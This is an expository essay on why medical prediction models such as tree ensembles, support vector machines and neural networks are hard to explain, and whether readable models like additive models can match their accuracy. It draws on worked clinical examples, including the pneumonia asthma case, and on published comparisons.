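Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones where ease of explanation matters. Three trees with 1,024 leaves each have about a billion possible combinations of one leaf per tree, while 48 trees with 64 leaves each, the same total number of leaves, have about 5 × 10^86. The advantage for a human reader is less clear, because following a patient through the deep trees would take 30 tests instead of 288, but each rule would have ten conditions instead of six.

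### Two linear models

Linear models behave differently. A computer can easily find the smallest change that would reverse one linear model's output, but the problem is NP-complete for a vote between two. The proof uses Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to an exact target. Suppose one linear model outputs yes when a patient's total is above the target, the other outputs yes when it is below, and the pair outputs yes if either model does. The pair then outputs no only when a patient's total equals the target, so finding out whether any patient could get a no requires solving Subset Sum.

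This is less of a problem for medicine than it sounds, because the difficulty depends on weights with many digits. If two regressions use 100 yes-or-no findings, with positive weights of up to 1 given to two decimal places, each total can take at most 10,001 values. A computer can tabulate the roughly 100 million pairs of totals, even though the findings can combine in about 10^30 ways. With only the five CURB-65 findings, the joint answers would fit on one page. The difficulty also depends on voting. If the hospital averaged the two models' totals instead, the average would be another linear model, as easy to explain as either of them.

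### Why software can still explain tree ensembles

Hospitals can already buy software that calculates Shapley values for large tree ensembles. This is consistent with the table because Shapley values are a different kind of output from those the table covers. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes Tree SHAP, an algorithm whose running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. For 500 trees of depth six, it takes about 1.2 million basic steps. Earlier exact methods, which went through every subset of the input features, would take about 670 billion steps for the same trees with 20 features.

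*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) explains that the algorithm works because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. The computer can therefore calculate them for each tree separately and add up the results. In the three-tree example, let the output be the share of votes for high risk, which rises from zero for the reference patient to two thirds for the 71-year-old because trees 1 and 3 change their votes. Age and breathing rate split the credit for tree 1 equally, and age and urea do the same for tree 3, so age has a Shapley value of one third and the other two have one sixth each. The earlier answer of one third for every finding was for the yes-or-no verdict. That verdict isn't a sum of the trees' votes, so the computer can't calculate its Shapley values one tree at a time.

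*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference is general. Two common versions of the Shapley value are tractable for tree ensembles that output a quantity, but not for those that output a class. A hospital could therefore get exact values for a risk of 8.3%, but has no such guarantee for the alert that goes off when the risk crosses a threshold. A third version, which accounts for how findings occur together in a real dataset, is NP-hard to compute even for a single tree. These results don't show whether clinicians learn anything useful from the values.

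### The unproved assumptions

Calling these problems intractable assumes that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check cannot be solved efficiently. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is already NP-complete for one tree, so the claim that it is strictly harder for an ensemble needs a further assumption.

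None of the results in the table depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents one of the refutations. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential, so they do not narrow the gap between P and NP. They also yield no new result for Subset Sum, the problem behind the result on two linear models, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

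Bassan and colleagues' finer results on the number of trees need one more assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. It implies that, for most of the five questions, the exponent in the running time must grow with the number of trees. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have guaranteed this assumption, but the assumption can hold even if the hypothesis is false. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) still bases new proofs on FPT ≠ W[1].

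### Hard for a computer, hard for a person

All of these results concern the worst case, as does the proof about neural networks. Researchers already translate tree ensembles into logical formulas and give them to general-purpose solvers, which can succeed on much easier cases.

The definitions may also be the wrong ones. A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the remaining findings, including combinations that no patient could have, such as a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) considered explanations that have to hold only for realistic inputs, as classified by a second model. Explaining even one decision tree can then be NP-hard, because the computation has to account for the second model as well.

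An explanation that is easy to compute can still leave a person with little understanding. Audemard and colleagues trained a single decision tree on images of handwritten digits and found one image whose classification had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. A computer can find one of these reasons quickly, but some differed in many of their pixels, so a reader who saw only one would know little about the rest.

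## Why do support vector machines and other non-linear models resist explanation?

Unlike a tree ensemble, which consists of questions about named findings, a support vector machine classifies a new patient by measuring how closely that patient resembles certain patients in the training data. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, count these models among the black boxes and point out that, unlike decision trees, they provide no chain of decision rules. The lack of rules cannot fully explain their opacity, because the pneumonia regression has none either and a doctor can easily retrace it. Support vector machines are hard to retrace because of how they measure resemblance.

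### The widest margin

Suppose a hospital wants to separate pneumonia patients who died from those who survived, using only their breathing rates. The survivors took 14, 18 and 22 breaths a minute, and the patients who died took 30 and 34. Any cut-off between 22 and 30 would separate the two groups. A support vector machine puts it at 26, because the halfway point leaves the widest gap, or *margin*, between the boundary and the nearest patients on either side. Only those two patients, called the *support vectors*, determine the boundary, so the hospital could delete the other three patients' data, train the model again and get the same cut-off.

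With two features the boundary is a straight line, and with three it is a flat plane. In both cases each feature has one weight, and which side a patient falls on depends on a weighted sum of the features, much as in the pneumonia regression.

Because real groups of patients overlap, developers let some training patients fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and choose how heavily to penalize this. Those patients also become support vectors, so a medical model can have hundreds of support vectors.

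A flat boundary also fails when both extremes of a measurement are dangerous. If patients who took 8 and 32 breaths a minute died and one who took 18 survived, no single cut-off separates the deaths from the survivor. But the squared distance from 20 breaths is 144 for both patients who died and 4 for the survivor, so a cut-off of 74 on this feature does separate them. It is equivalent to two cut-offs on the original scale, at about 11 and 29 breaths a minute.

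A kernel has the same effect as adding many such features, but the computer doesn't have to calculate them. The kernel takes the findings of two patients and returns one number. The computer would get the same number if it calculated all the extra features for both patients, multiplied each value for one patient by the matching value for the other, and added the products. Training and prediction need no other information about the patients' features.

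### Three stored patients

The trained model scores a new patient, *x*, by comparing *x* with each support vector:

score = w₁K(x, x₁) + w₂K(x, x₂) + … + constant

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the support vectors, and *K* is the kernel. The weights are positive for support vectors from patients who died and negative for those from patients who survived. If the score is positive, the model predicts that the new patient will die.

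A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K = e^(−d²/2), where K is the similarity between two patients and *d* is the distance between them. Identical patients have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards zero as they differ. In the invented model below, a difference of 10 years or of 5 breaths a minute counts as one unit, and d² is the sum of the two squared differences. The new patient is the 71-year-old who takes 32 breaths a minute.

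| Support vector | Outcome | Weight | Similarity to the 71-year-old | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 76, 34 breaths | Died | 1.46 | 0.81 | 1.18 |
| Aged 61, 27 breaths | Survived | −0.79 | 0.37 | −0.29 |
| Aged 81, 22 breaths | Survived | −0.67 | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| Constant | | | | −0.33 |
| Total | | | | 0.51 |

Training would produce these weights if no other patient lay inside the margin or on its edge. The model predicts that the 71-year-old will die. Developers need a further step to turn the score of 0.51 into a probability.

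No parameter in the table describes the effect of age. A 61-year-old with the same breathing rate would score −0.39, so ten more years change the prediction from survival to death. A 96-year-old would score −0.18, which again predicts survival. That patient is unlike all three support vectors, so every similarity is small and the score moves back towards the constant. More training patients in their nineties would probably correct this mistake. But finding it meant trying different ages, because nobody could have spotted it by reading the three weights.

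A support vector machine compares a patient with earlier ones, as doctors do, but its support vectors are borderline cases and cases on the wrong side of the boundary, whereas a doctor would normally cite a typical case. With only three support vectors, one could reasonably argue that this method is still closer to a doctor's reasoning than a regression is. In practice, there are far more. With 1,000 support vectors and 46 input features, one prediction compares 46,000 pairs of values, which would take a person nearly 13 hours at one pair a second. The result would be 1,000 contributions, each belonging to a whole patient instead of a finding.

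### What the kernel does to "age"

The 71-year-old's similarity of 0.81 to the first support vector is the product of a similarity in age (0.88) and a similarity in breathing rate (0.92). The effect of a change in age therefore depends on how closely the breathing rates match. With 46 features, the similarity is a product of 46 factors, so every feature interacts with every other.

The polynomial kernel makes the interactions easier to count. It multiplies the two patients' values for each feature, adds up the products, adds 1 and raises the result to a chosen power. With a power of 3, the model is equivalent to a linear model whose terms are the input features and all their products of up to three factors. For 46 features, that means:

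- 46 terms for the features themselves
- 1,081 products of two factors, including squares
- 17,296 products of three factors

Of these 18,423 terms, 1,128 contain age. One is age alone, and the others include age squared, age times urea, and age times urea times breathing rate. A developer could work out the weight on age alone but would learn little from it about an older patient, because the other 1,127 terms also change with age.

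For the Gaussian kernel, the equivalent linear model has infinitely many terms, because expanding the exponential gives products of input variables of every length. Nobody could write out all of its weights, even in principle.

A support vector machine's training is easier to understand than its inference, as was true of Burrell's spam filter. Even with a curved boundary, the machine normally has one best solution for a given kernel, penalty and set of patients.

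### Reading a brain scan's weights

In 2008 Stefan Klöppel and colleagues used support vector machines to detect Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans. The models correctly classified up to 96% of patients whose diagnosis had been confirmed by post-mortem. They also distinguished patients with mild, clinically diagnosed Alzheimer's from healthy people of similar age in 89% of cases. A model trained on scans from one centre worked on scans from another.

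The input features were measurements of grey matter at points throughout the brain. A scan can have hundreds of thousands of these points, while such studies often have only dozens of patients. A kernel suits this imbalance because it requires only one similarity for each pair of patients, so forty patients require 780 similarities, however detailed the scans are.

Klöppel's models were linear, so each point in the brain had its own weight. Gotsopoulos and colleagues (2018) write that a typical way to interpret a linear classifier of brain scans is to map these weights, but that this is not feasible for non-linear kernel models or deep networks. They add that nobody has proved in general that non-linear classifiers do better on functional MRI, which records brain activity, although there are hints they might. A researcher who wants an understandable model therefore has good reason to choose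 a linear one, map its weights and look for the disease where the weights are large.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that interpreting a linear model's weights can go badly wrong. They imagine a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. The surgeon could remove tissue unrelated to the brain function in question and miss tissue that is involved in it.

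### A weight that cancels noise

The problem arises because a model can use one feature to correct another. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people, so a model has to adjust for age to detect a suspicious reading.

Suppose, for example, that a healthy person's systolic pressure is 90 plus half their age, that the disease raises it by 20, and that the disease is equally common at all ages.

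| Patient | Blood pressure | Half of age | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40, healthy | 110 | 20 | 90 |
| Aged 80, healthy | 130 | 40 | 90 |
| Aged 40, ill | 130 | 20 | 110 |
| Aged 80, ill | 150 | 40 | 110 |

A blood pressure reading of 130 could belong to a healthy 80-year-old or an ill 40-year-old. After subtracting half the patient's age from the reading, a cut-off of 100 classifies everyone correctly. The best linear model therefore gives blood pressure a weight of 1 and age a weight of −0.5. A reader might conclude that old age protects against the disease, even though age has no connection with it. Statisticians call a feature like age in this model a *suppressor variable*.

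The suppressor can have the larger weight. A formula in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) implies that the ratio of the two weights depends only on how strongly the unwanted influence affects each feature. If blood pressure rose by 2 points a year instead of half a point, age would have twice the weight of blood pressure and still be uninformative about the disease by itself. In an example from Haufe and Meinecke's team, one measurement had a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and another had 0.04. The best linear combination reached 0.92 and gave the nearly uncorrelated measurement twice the weight of the other.

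The team then simulated 100 datasets with 64 measurement channels arranged in a grid. The signal of interest appeared in two corners. A much stronger distracting signal appeared in one of those corners and in a third. Every classifier gave large weights to the third corner, although it contained none of the signal of interest. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. For ordinary logistic regression, the correlation between the map of weights and the true map of the signal was only 0.44.

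Penalties that shrink the weights raised this to 0.76 at best. People often recommend one of these penalties, which sets many weights to zero, for making a model readable. It does not reliably drop suppressors, because the model would be less accurate without them. Removing age from the blood pressure model, for example, would make two of the four patients indistinguishable.

Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models. The researcher calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output instead of reading the weights. Covariance measures how far the two rise and fall together across patients. In the blood pressure example, it is 100 for blood pressure and 0 for age. In the simulation, maps made this way had correlations of at least 0.96 with the true one. In real recordings of electrical activity from the scalp of a person resting with closed eyes, the corrected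 maps closely matched the effect of single sources inside the brain, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.27 to 0.56 for the raw weights.

A popular measure of importance shuffles one feature's values among patients and records the loss of accuracy. According to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), this measure also assigns importance to suppressors. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted the remedy to non-linear models. Their method approximates the model around one case with a linear model, then corrects the linear model's weights. It produced fewer false attributions than other methods on a benchmark of artificial images.

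It is harder to establish how often suppressors matter in medicine, because in real data nobody knows in advance which features are related to the outcome. A model probably gives an unrelated feature a high weight in only a minority of datasets.

*Scrutinizing XAI* concludes that such examples refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. This goes too far, because it conflates understanding the model with understanding the disease. The weight of −0.5 describes the model correctly. Among patients with the same blood pressure, the older ones really are less likely to be ill, and "with the other findings unchanged" is part of what a weight means. If the 80-year-old with a reading of 130 asks why the model classified them as healthy, the answer is their age, which the corrected map sets to zero. The weights therefore explain the model better than the map does, although the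 map is the better guide to the disease. The weights are dangerous for the surgeon, who cares about the brain, but they do not make the model's computation any harder to follow.

### "Non-linear models" as a category

Hatherley's examples of opaque models match a list in *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti and colleagues, 2018): neural networks, deep neural networks, tree ensembles, support vector machines and "non-linear models". The list records the models that researchers had tried to explain in the papers under review, and was never meant as a theory of what makes a model opaque. The survey also defines a black box as any model whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but uninterpretable, so the term covers both concealment and cognitive mismatch.

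"Non-linear models" is the weakest entry. Guidotti and colleagues define them by a function that is "a nonlinear combination of the model parameters", whereas a reader cares about how the output responds to the patient's findings. A model that adds 0.001 times the square of the patient's age is curved in age but linear in its parameters, so the definition excludes it. Read strictly, the definition includes the pneumonia regression, because the regression's last step converts the weighted sum into a probability along a curve.

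The definition also clashes with the survey's own examples of interpretable models, which include rational functions, meaning one polynomial divided by another. The body's removal of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, follows such a function:

rate of removal = V × C / (K + C)

*C* is the drug's concentration in the blood, *V* is the fastest rate at which the body can remove it, and *K* is the concentration at which removal runs at half that rate. The formula would count as a black box because it is non-linear in *K*, but it would also count as interpretable because it is a rational function. Pharmacists have no trouble with it, and can tell from it that once removal is close to its limit, a small increase in the dose can cause a large rise in concentration.

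The survey's tables list only one paper under "non-linear models", by Haufe and Meinecke's team. That paper analyses linear models, offers its remedy "for the linear case" and mentions only in passing that non-linear models have the same difficulties, but the survey describes its method as a way to transform non-linear models into linear, interpretable ones. The survey also notes that linear models may use features that are hard for people to interpret. It attributes this to a model fitting its training data imperfectly, although suppressors can cause it even in the best possible model.

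### Curves that a doctor can read

A non-linear model can still be easy to follow. An *additive model* replaces each weight in a regression with a curve, so a feature's effect can rise, level off or reverse, but the model still adds the separate effects together. The survey cites research that treats such models as the gold standard of intelligibility when each term involves only one feature. Researchers have used additive models to predict pneumonia risk.

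Suppose an additive model has a constant of −3.5 and three curves, for age, breathing rate and temperature. The age curve is 0.4 at 71, and the breathing curve is 0.7 at 32 breaths a minute. The temperature curve is U-shaped, with values of 0 at 37°C, 0.6 at 35°C and 0.9 at 41°C. If the 71-year-old's temperature is normal, the total is −2.4 and the risk is 8.3%, as in the regression. At 35°C, the total is −1.8 and the risk is 14.2%. A doctor could read all of this from three small graphs, one at a time.

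Such graphs can mislead readers about the disease in the same way as weights, a point Haufe, Wilming and colleagues make about additive models. In the blood pressure example, the graph for age would slope downwards, but it would still be a complete record of what the model does.

Additive models lose this advantage as interactions accumulate. Showing an interaction between two features takes a heat map instead of a graph, with age on one axis, breathing rate on the other and shading for the effect. With 46 features, there are 1,035 possible maps. An interaction among three features takes a stack of maps, and Halford's experiments suggest that even experts struggle once four variables interact.

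Models without interactions can also be too large to understand. Burrell's linear spam filter, for example, has 1,899 weights. Guidotti and colleagues likewise say that rules, trees and linear models are interpretable only at "human-reasonable sizes". Even a small model can be hard to understand if its features have no names. Developers sometimes compress the activity of thousands of genes into a few combined quantities before they train a classifier. A doctor could easily read three graphs of those quantities but would struggle to connect them with anything doctors know.

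### A criterion

A model is opaque through cognitive mismatch when it has no description that a person could use. A usable description is accurate, short enough to survey, divided into parts that a reader can consider separately or a few at a time, and expressed in quantities that the reader can name.

The criterion must cover *any* accurate description of a model, because the formula may be a poor description. The invented support vector machine with three stored patients uses a Gaussian kernel, so its equivalent linear model has infinitely many terms. But the original model has only two input features, age and breathing rate, so a computer could colour a chart of them to show where it predicts death. The chart would show the doctor the entire model on one page, including its odd predictions for 96-year-olds.

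| Model | Non-linear in its features? | Shortest useful description | Features to consider together | Named features? | Mismatch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model with three curves | Yes | 3 graphs | 1 | Yes | No |
| Gaussian support vector machine, 2 features | Yes | 1 chart | 2 | Yes | No |
| Gaussian support vector machine, 46 features | Yes | None known | Up to 46 | Yes | Yes |
| Spam filter | No | 1,899 weights | 1 | Yes | For the whole filter, less so for one email |
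| Linear classifier of brain scans | No | Hundreds of thousands of weights | 1 | Only by position in the brain | Yes |
| Additive model of three unnamed gene combinations | Yes | 3 graphs | 1 | No | Yes |

Usually, the most anyone can claim is that no simpler description of a model is known. A support vector machine with 46 features might in practice depend on only three of them, and somebody who discovered this could replace the thousands of terms in its formula with a few charts. The mismatch would then have come from the description people were using, since the model itself was simpler than its formula made it look.

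## Could a simpler model do the same clinical work?

Burrell wrote that useful machine-learning models have "a degree of unavoidable complexity". If that holds for medicine, a hospital that wants accurate predictions has to accept the mismatch. The claim can be tested task by task, and it fails for a task if someone builds a model that doctors can follow and that predicts as well as the opaque one.

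### An inherent tension or a myth?

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US military's research agency, is the best-known statement of a trade-off between predictive accuracy and explainability. It describes "an inherent tension" between the two, with deep learning as an example of high accuracy and decision trees as an example of high explainability.

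DARPA gave no data for this, but there is a good argument for it. A flexible family of models includes simple ones as special cases. A deep network can represent anything a logistic regression can, as well as interactions between findings that the regression cannot. With unlimited data and perfect training, the flexible family would never do worse, and it would do better whenever the outcome depended on something the simple family could not represent.

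In medicine, lost accuracy harms patients. If an opaque model finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a readable one finds 87, with the same number of false alarms, the readable model misses 30 more of every 1,000 cancers. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Alex John London, who calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for the lost accuracy.

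Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Her main claim is that on well-prepared tables of meaningful features, such as age and laboratory results, a logistic regression or a short list of rules often does about as well as boosted trees or a deep network. Because real datasets are finite, a flexible model can also fit noise.

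Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset, because in a real project the analysts look at the results, correct the data and train again. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. Their most accurate models were small and had meaningful features.

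The two positions conflict less than the words "inherent" and "myth" suggest. DARPA says only that the most accurate methods are "often" the least explainable, and its announcement names as promising a rule-learning method that Rudin helped develop. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might need a black box, though she had not encountered such a task. DARPA and Rudin differ mainly over what a developer should assume at the start. A developer who assumes the trade-off has no reason to find out whether a readable model would be as accurate.

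Looking for one can be hard work. Rudin describes the search for a good set of rules as minimising this quantity:

share of training patients misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best set of rules is computationally hard, so older software adds one condition at a time. Rudin says this software might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. A poor result from a standard decision tree is therefore weak evidence that no good small model exists.

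### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the most detailed medical example, a pneumonia study from the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate of the several methods they compared. On one dataset, when a patient who died was paired with one who survived, a network gave the first patient the higher risk in 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression. On a second dataset, the network's lead was only about two percentage points. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients.

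The reason was the asthma pattern that Lipton also describes, which another method had learned as an explicit rule. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

The records therefore showed the risk to asthma patients who had received intensive treatment, but the hospital would have used the model to decide who needed treatment. Sending asthma patients home as low-risk would have taken away the care that had kept their death rate low.

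The team inferred that the neural network had learned this rule because the simpler rule-based system had, but nobody saw it inside the network itself. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to rate them as low-risk.

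The logistic regression, too, had learned that asthma lowers risk, but its mistake was in a single negative weight. Suppose the invented pneumonia regression gave asthma a weight of −0.5. If the 71-year-old had asthma, the predicted risk would fall from 8.3% to 5.2%. Setting that weight to zero would return the prediction to 8.3% and would not change the predictions for patients without asthma.

### An additive model on the same patients

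Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset with additive models, which give each feature its own curve. The dataset had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home, using 3,956 features and nearly 300,000 patients. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model ranked the two patients correctly.

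| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.32% | 75.23% |
| Random forest | 84.60% | 76.71% |
| Boosting | 84.93% | 78.35% |
| Additive model | 85.42% | 77.95% |
| Additive model with some pairs of features | 85.76% | 78.33% |

An additive model performed best on the pneumonia data and practically tied for first on the other task. The table doesn't include the neural network from the 1990s, but a two-point lead over logistic regression would put it roughly level with the best additive model.

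The pneumonia results also show that the task required little complexity. The last model used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, which improved its ranking by only a third of a percentage point. Much of the logistic regression's shortfall probably came from the cut-offs medical experts had used to divide each measurement into ranges, such as ages 69 to 72 and 73 to 75. The additive model lost about one percentage point when Caruana and colleagues gave it the same ranges.

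The additive model had also learned the asthma pattern. Its curves showed two similar patterns that the original study had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports the same pattern for heart disease and suggests that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain and heart disease patterns without anyone knowing. The heart-rate curve revealed a gap in the records. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. The hospitals had apparently entered normal heart rates as zero.

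An expert can delete the asthma curve, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without retraining the model. This may not remove the whole problem, because the 46 features include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could carry part of the same pattern. The expert also has to supply the correct value from medical knowledge, since the records do not show how asthma patients would have fared without intensive care.

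Test accuracy would not reveal the danger either. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that a model scores well on the test patients by predicting that asthma lowers risk, because those patients had received the same treatment. He considers the unedited model good for health insurers, who can use predictions of outcomes under usual care, but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. The repaired model would probably score slightly lower on past records and be safer to use. An accuracy gap measured on such records can therefore overstate what a hospital loses by choosing a model it can edit.

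The model for hospital readmission is much harder to read because it has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues therefore sort the terms for each patient, and usually fewer than 100 of them matter. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from counts of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the previous year. A doctor could follow that prediction, but nobody could keep the whole model in mind.

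### Tables of clinical values

*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2019 review of 145 comparisons on tables of this kind, all with a low risk of bias. On average, machine learning ranked patients no better than logistic regression. The review provided little evidence about other kinds of performance, because 56 of its 71 studies did not report whether the predicted risks matched the actual rates, and only one looked at whether decisions based on the model would do more good than harm.

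Hu and colleagues think that clinical tables tend to favour logistic regression. These tables are often small and full of errors, and contain a few features that doctors already know are important and that have fairly simple effects. A random forest may need more than 20 times as many outcome events, such as deaths, per candidate feature as a logistic regression to reach stable performance.

Reviews of particular diseases mostly find that machine learning has little or no advantage over regression. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* cites a review that found negligible improvement over regression in predicting five-year survival from breast cancer. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit from having a blocked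 artery reopened. The regression models ranked patients correctly 83% of the time on average, ranging from 78% to 87%, while the machine-learning models averaged 81% and ranged from 65% to 98%. These figures come from different groups of patients, so they do not show which method is better, but flexible models trained on small samples would be expected to vary this widely. In *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults with HIV, logistic regression performed slightly better than the more complex models.

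The strongest recent challenge comes from pretrained models, especially TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained on millions of artificial tables. A hospital gives the network a table of past patients and their outcomes, along with the new patient's data, and it produces a prediction without further training. The mismatch is greater than with a tree ensemble, because none of TabPFN's parameters was set for the disease in question.

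*Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* tested a range of models on eight hospital datasets. The top group included TabPFN, a neural network designed for tables, and CatBoost, a boosted-tree method. Most of the other neural networks designed for tables were unstable, and some did worse than simple models. TabPFN also ranked patients best in *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, a study of sudden kidney damage. In *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN*, it ranked patients correctly 82% of the time, compared with 79% for a random forest and 73% for logistic regression, all using the same ten features. The gap is large, but the sample was small and the logistic regression's score varied by about nine points between rounds of testing.

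*Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports the result in its title, so TabPFN's lead may not be general. But if a tree ensemble matched a pretrained network, the hospital would still be choosing between two opaque models.

The Parkinson's comparison also left out the most relevant competitor, an additive model. It set TabPFN against a random forest and a logistic regression, both of which the additive model beat on the pneumonia data. When an opaque model beats a plain logistic regression, the difference may come from curved effects that a doctor could read from a graph. Rudin adds that researchers have reason to tune their new method more carefully than the old ones they compare it with, because journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains or none.

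### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin traces these near-ties to the limits of the data. For any dataset, the models whose accuracy comes within a chosen margin of the best form what statisticians call the *Rashomon set*. If this set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably includes some simple models.

The two invented pneumonia models, the regression and the network with two hidden units, give similar risks for patients with normal urea and blood pressure. The other three findings divide these patients into eight groups, and the models agree to within two percentage points on all eight. They differ most for confused patients of 65 or over who are not breathing fast, with a predicted risk of 9.1% from the regression and 10.9% from the network. A hospital would need records of about 1,100 such patients before a gap of that size reached twice the standard error. With fewer, it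 could hardly tell from that group which model was right, and might as well use the one that doctors can read.

The argument gives a reason to search for a simple model but does not guarantee that one exists. Rudin herself writes that a large set "probably" contains one. The search can fail in at least two ways.

More data can rule out the simple models. With records of 100,000 patients of that kind, the hospital could easily tell 9.1% from 10.9%, and if the network's figure was right, any strict margin would exclude the regression. This will happen more often where datasets are large and interactions are strong.

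The set of equally accurate models can also be large without containing a readable one. Millions of different networks may classify moles equally well, but no short formula based on individual pixels will match them, because the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that this kind of simplicity "does not make sense" for images.

Two models that perform equally well on one hospital's records may not do so elsewhere. Makino's mammography networks found soft tissue cancers about equally well but used different detail, so a change of scanner could affect one more than the other. The same applies to a simple model and the complex one it replaces, so a hospital would have to test both on new patients. Rudin sees an advantage in having many equally good models, since a medical expert can choose the one that makes the most sense.

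### Images and signals

For images and sound, Rudin agrees that the choice of algorithm matters and that deep learning brings major gains. She proposes changing the network so that part of its computation follows the way people explain pictures to each other. A *prototype network* adds a final layer that stores parts of training images as typical examples of each class. To identify a bird, it compares parts of the new photograph with stored examples, such as a sparrow's head, throat and feathers, scores each similarity, and adds up the weighted scores for each species. These comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues built them from, though harder to train.

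In 2021 Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues adapted the design to mammograms. Their network compares the edge of a breast mass with examples that radiologists have labelled, for instance as spiky or smooth, and uses the result to predict whether the mass is malignant. It classified the edges at least as accurately as an ordinary network trained on the same images.

Barnett and colleagues later built a similar network for EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. The network sorts recordings from critically ill patients into six patterns and shows similar examples. Eight medical professionals classified 100 recordings with and without its help, and their accuracy rose from 47% to 71%. An accurate model that showed no examples might also have helped them, so the result does not isolate the value of interpretability.

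Prototype networks reduce the mismatch without removing it. A radiologist can see which stored example the network matched to a mass, and can object if the two look nothing alike. But the similarity score comes from the layers of an ordinary deep network. If the score is 0.9, the radiologist cannot tell whether it reflects the spikes on the edge of the mass or some fine texture around them. By the standard applied to support vector machines, the last step is readable, but the internal features that feed it still have no names.

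### Where the mismatch is a choice

The evidence supports different answers for different clinical tasks.

| Task | How the most readable model compares | Is the mismatch a choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death from pneumonia, from 46 findings | Slightly more accurate than tree ensembles | Yes |
| Return to hospital, from 3,956 features | Level with boosting, but with over 4,000 terms | Yes for one prediction, no for the whole model |
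| Other yes-or-no risks from small or medium tables | Usually about level | Usually |
| Tables on which TabPFN leads | Logistic regression is behind, and additive models need testing | Unknown |
| Breast masses and EEG patterns | Prototype networks can match ordinary ones | Partly |
| Most other diagnosis from raw images, signals or free text | No fully readable model is known to be as accurate | No, for now |

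Burrell's "unavoidable complexity" is therefore a reasonable description of image-based diagnosis, but not of most bedside risk scores. Both judgments depend on current evidence, since someone could still find an interpretable model that performs as well on a task where none does today.

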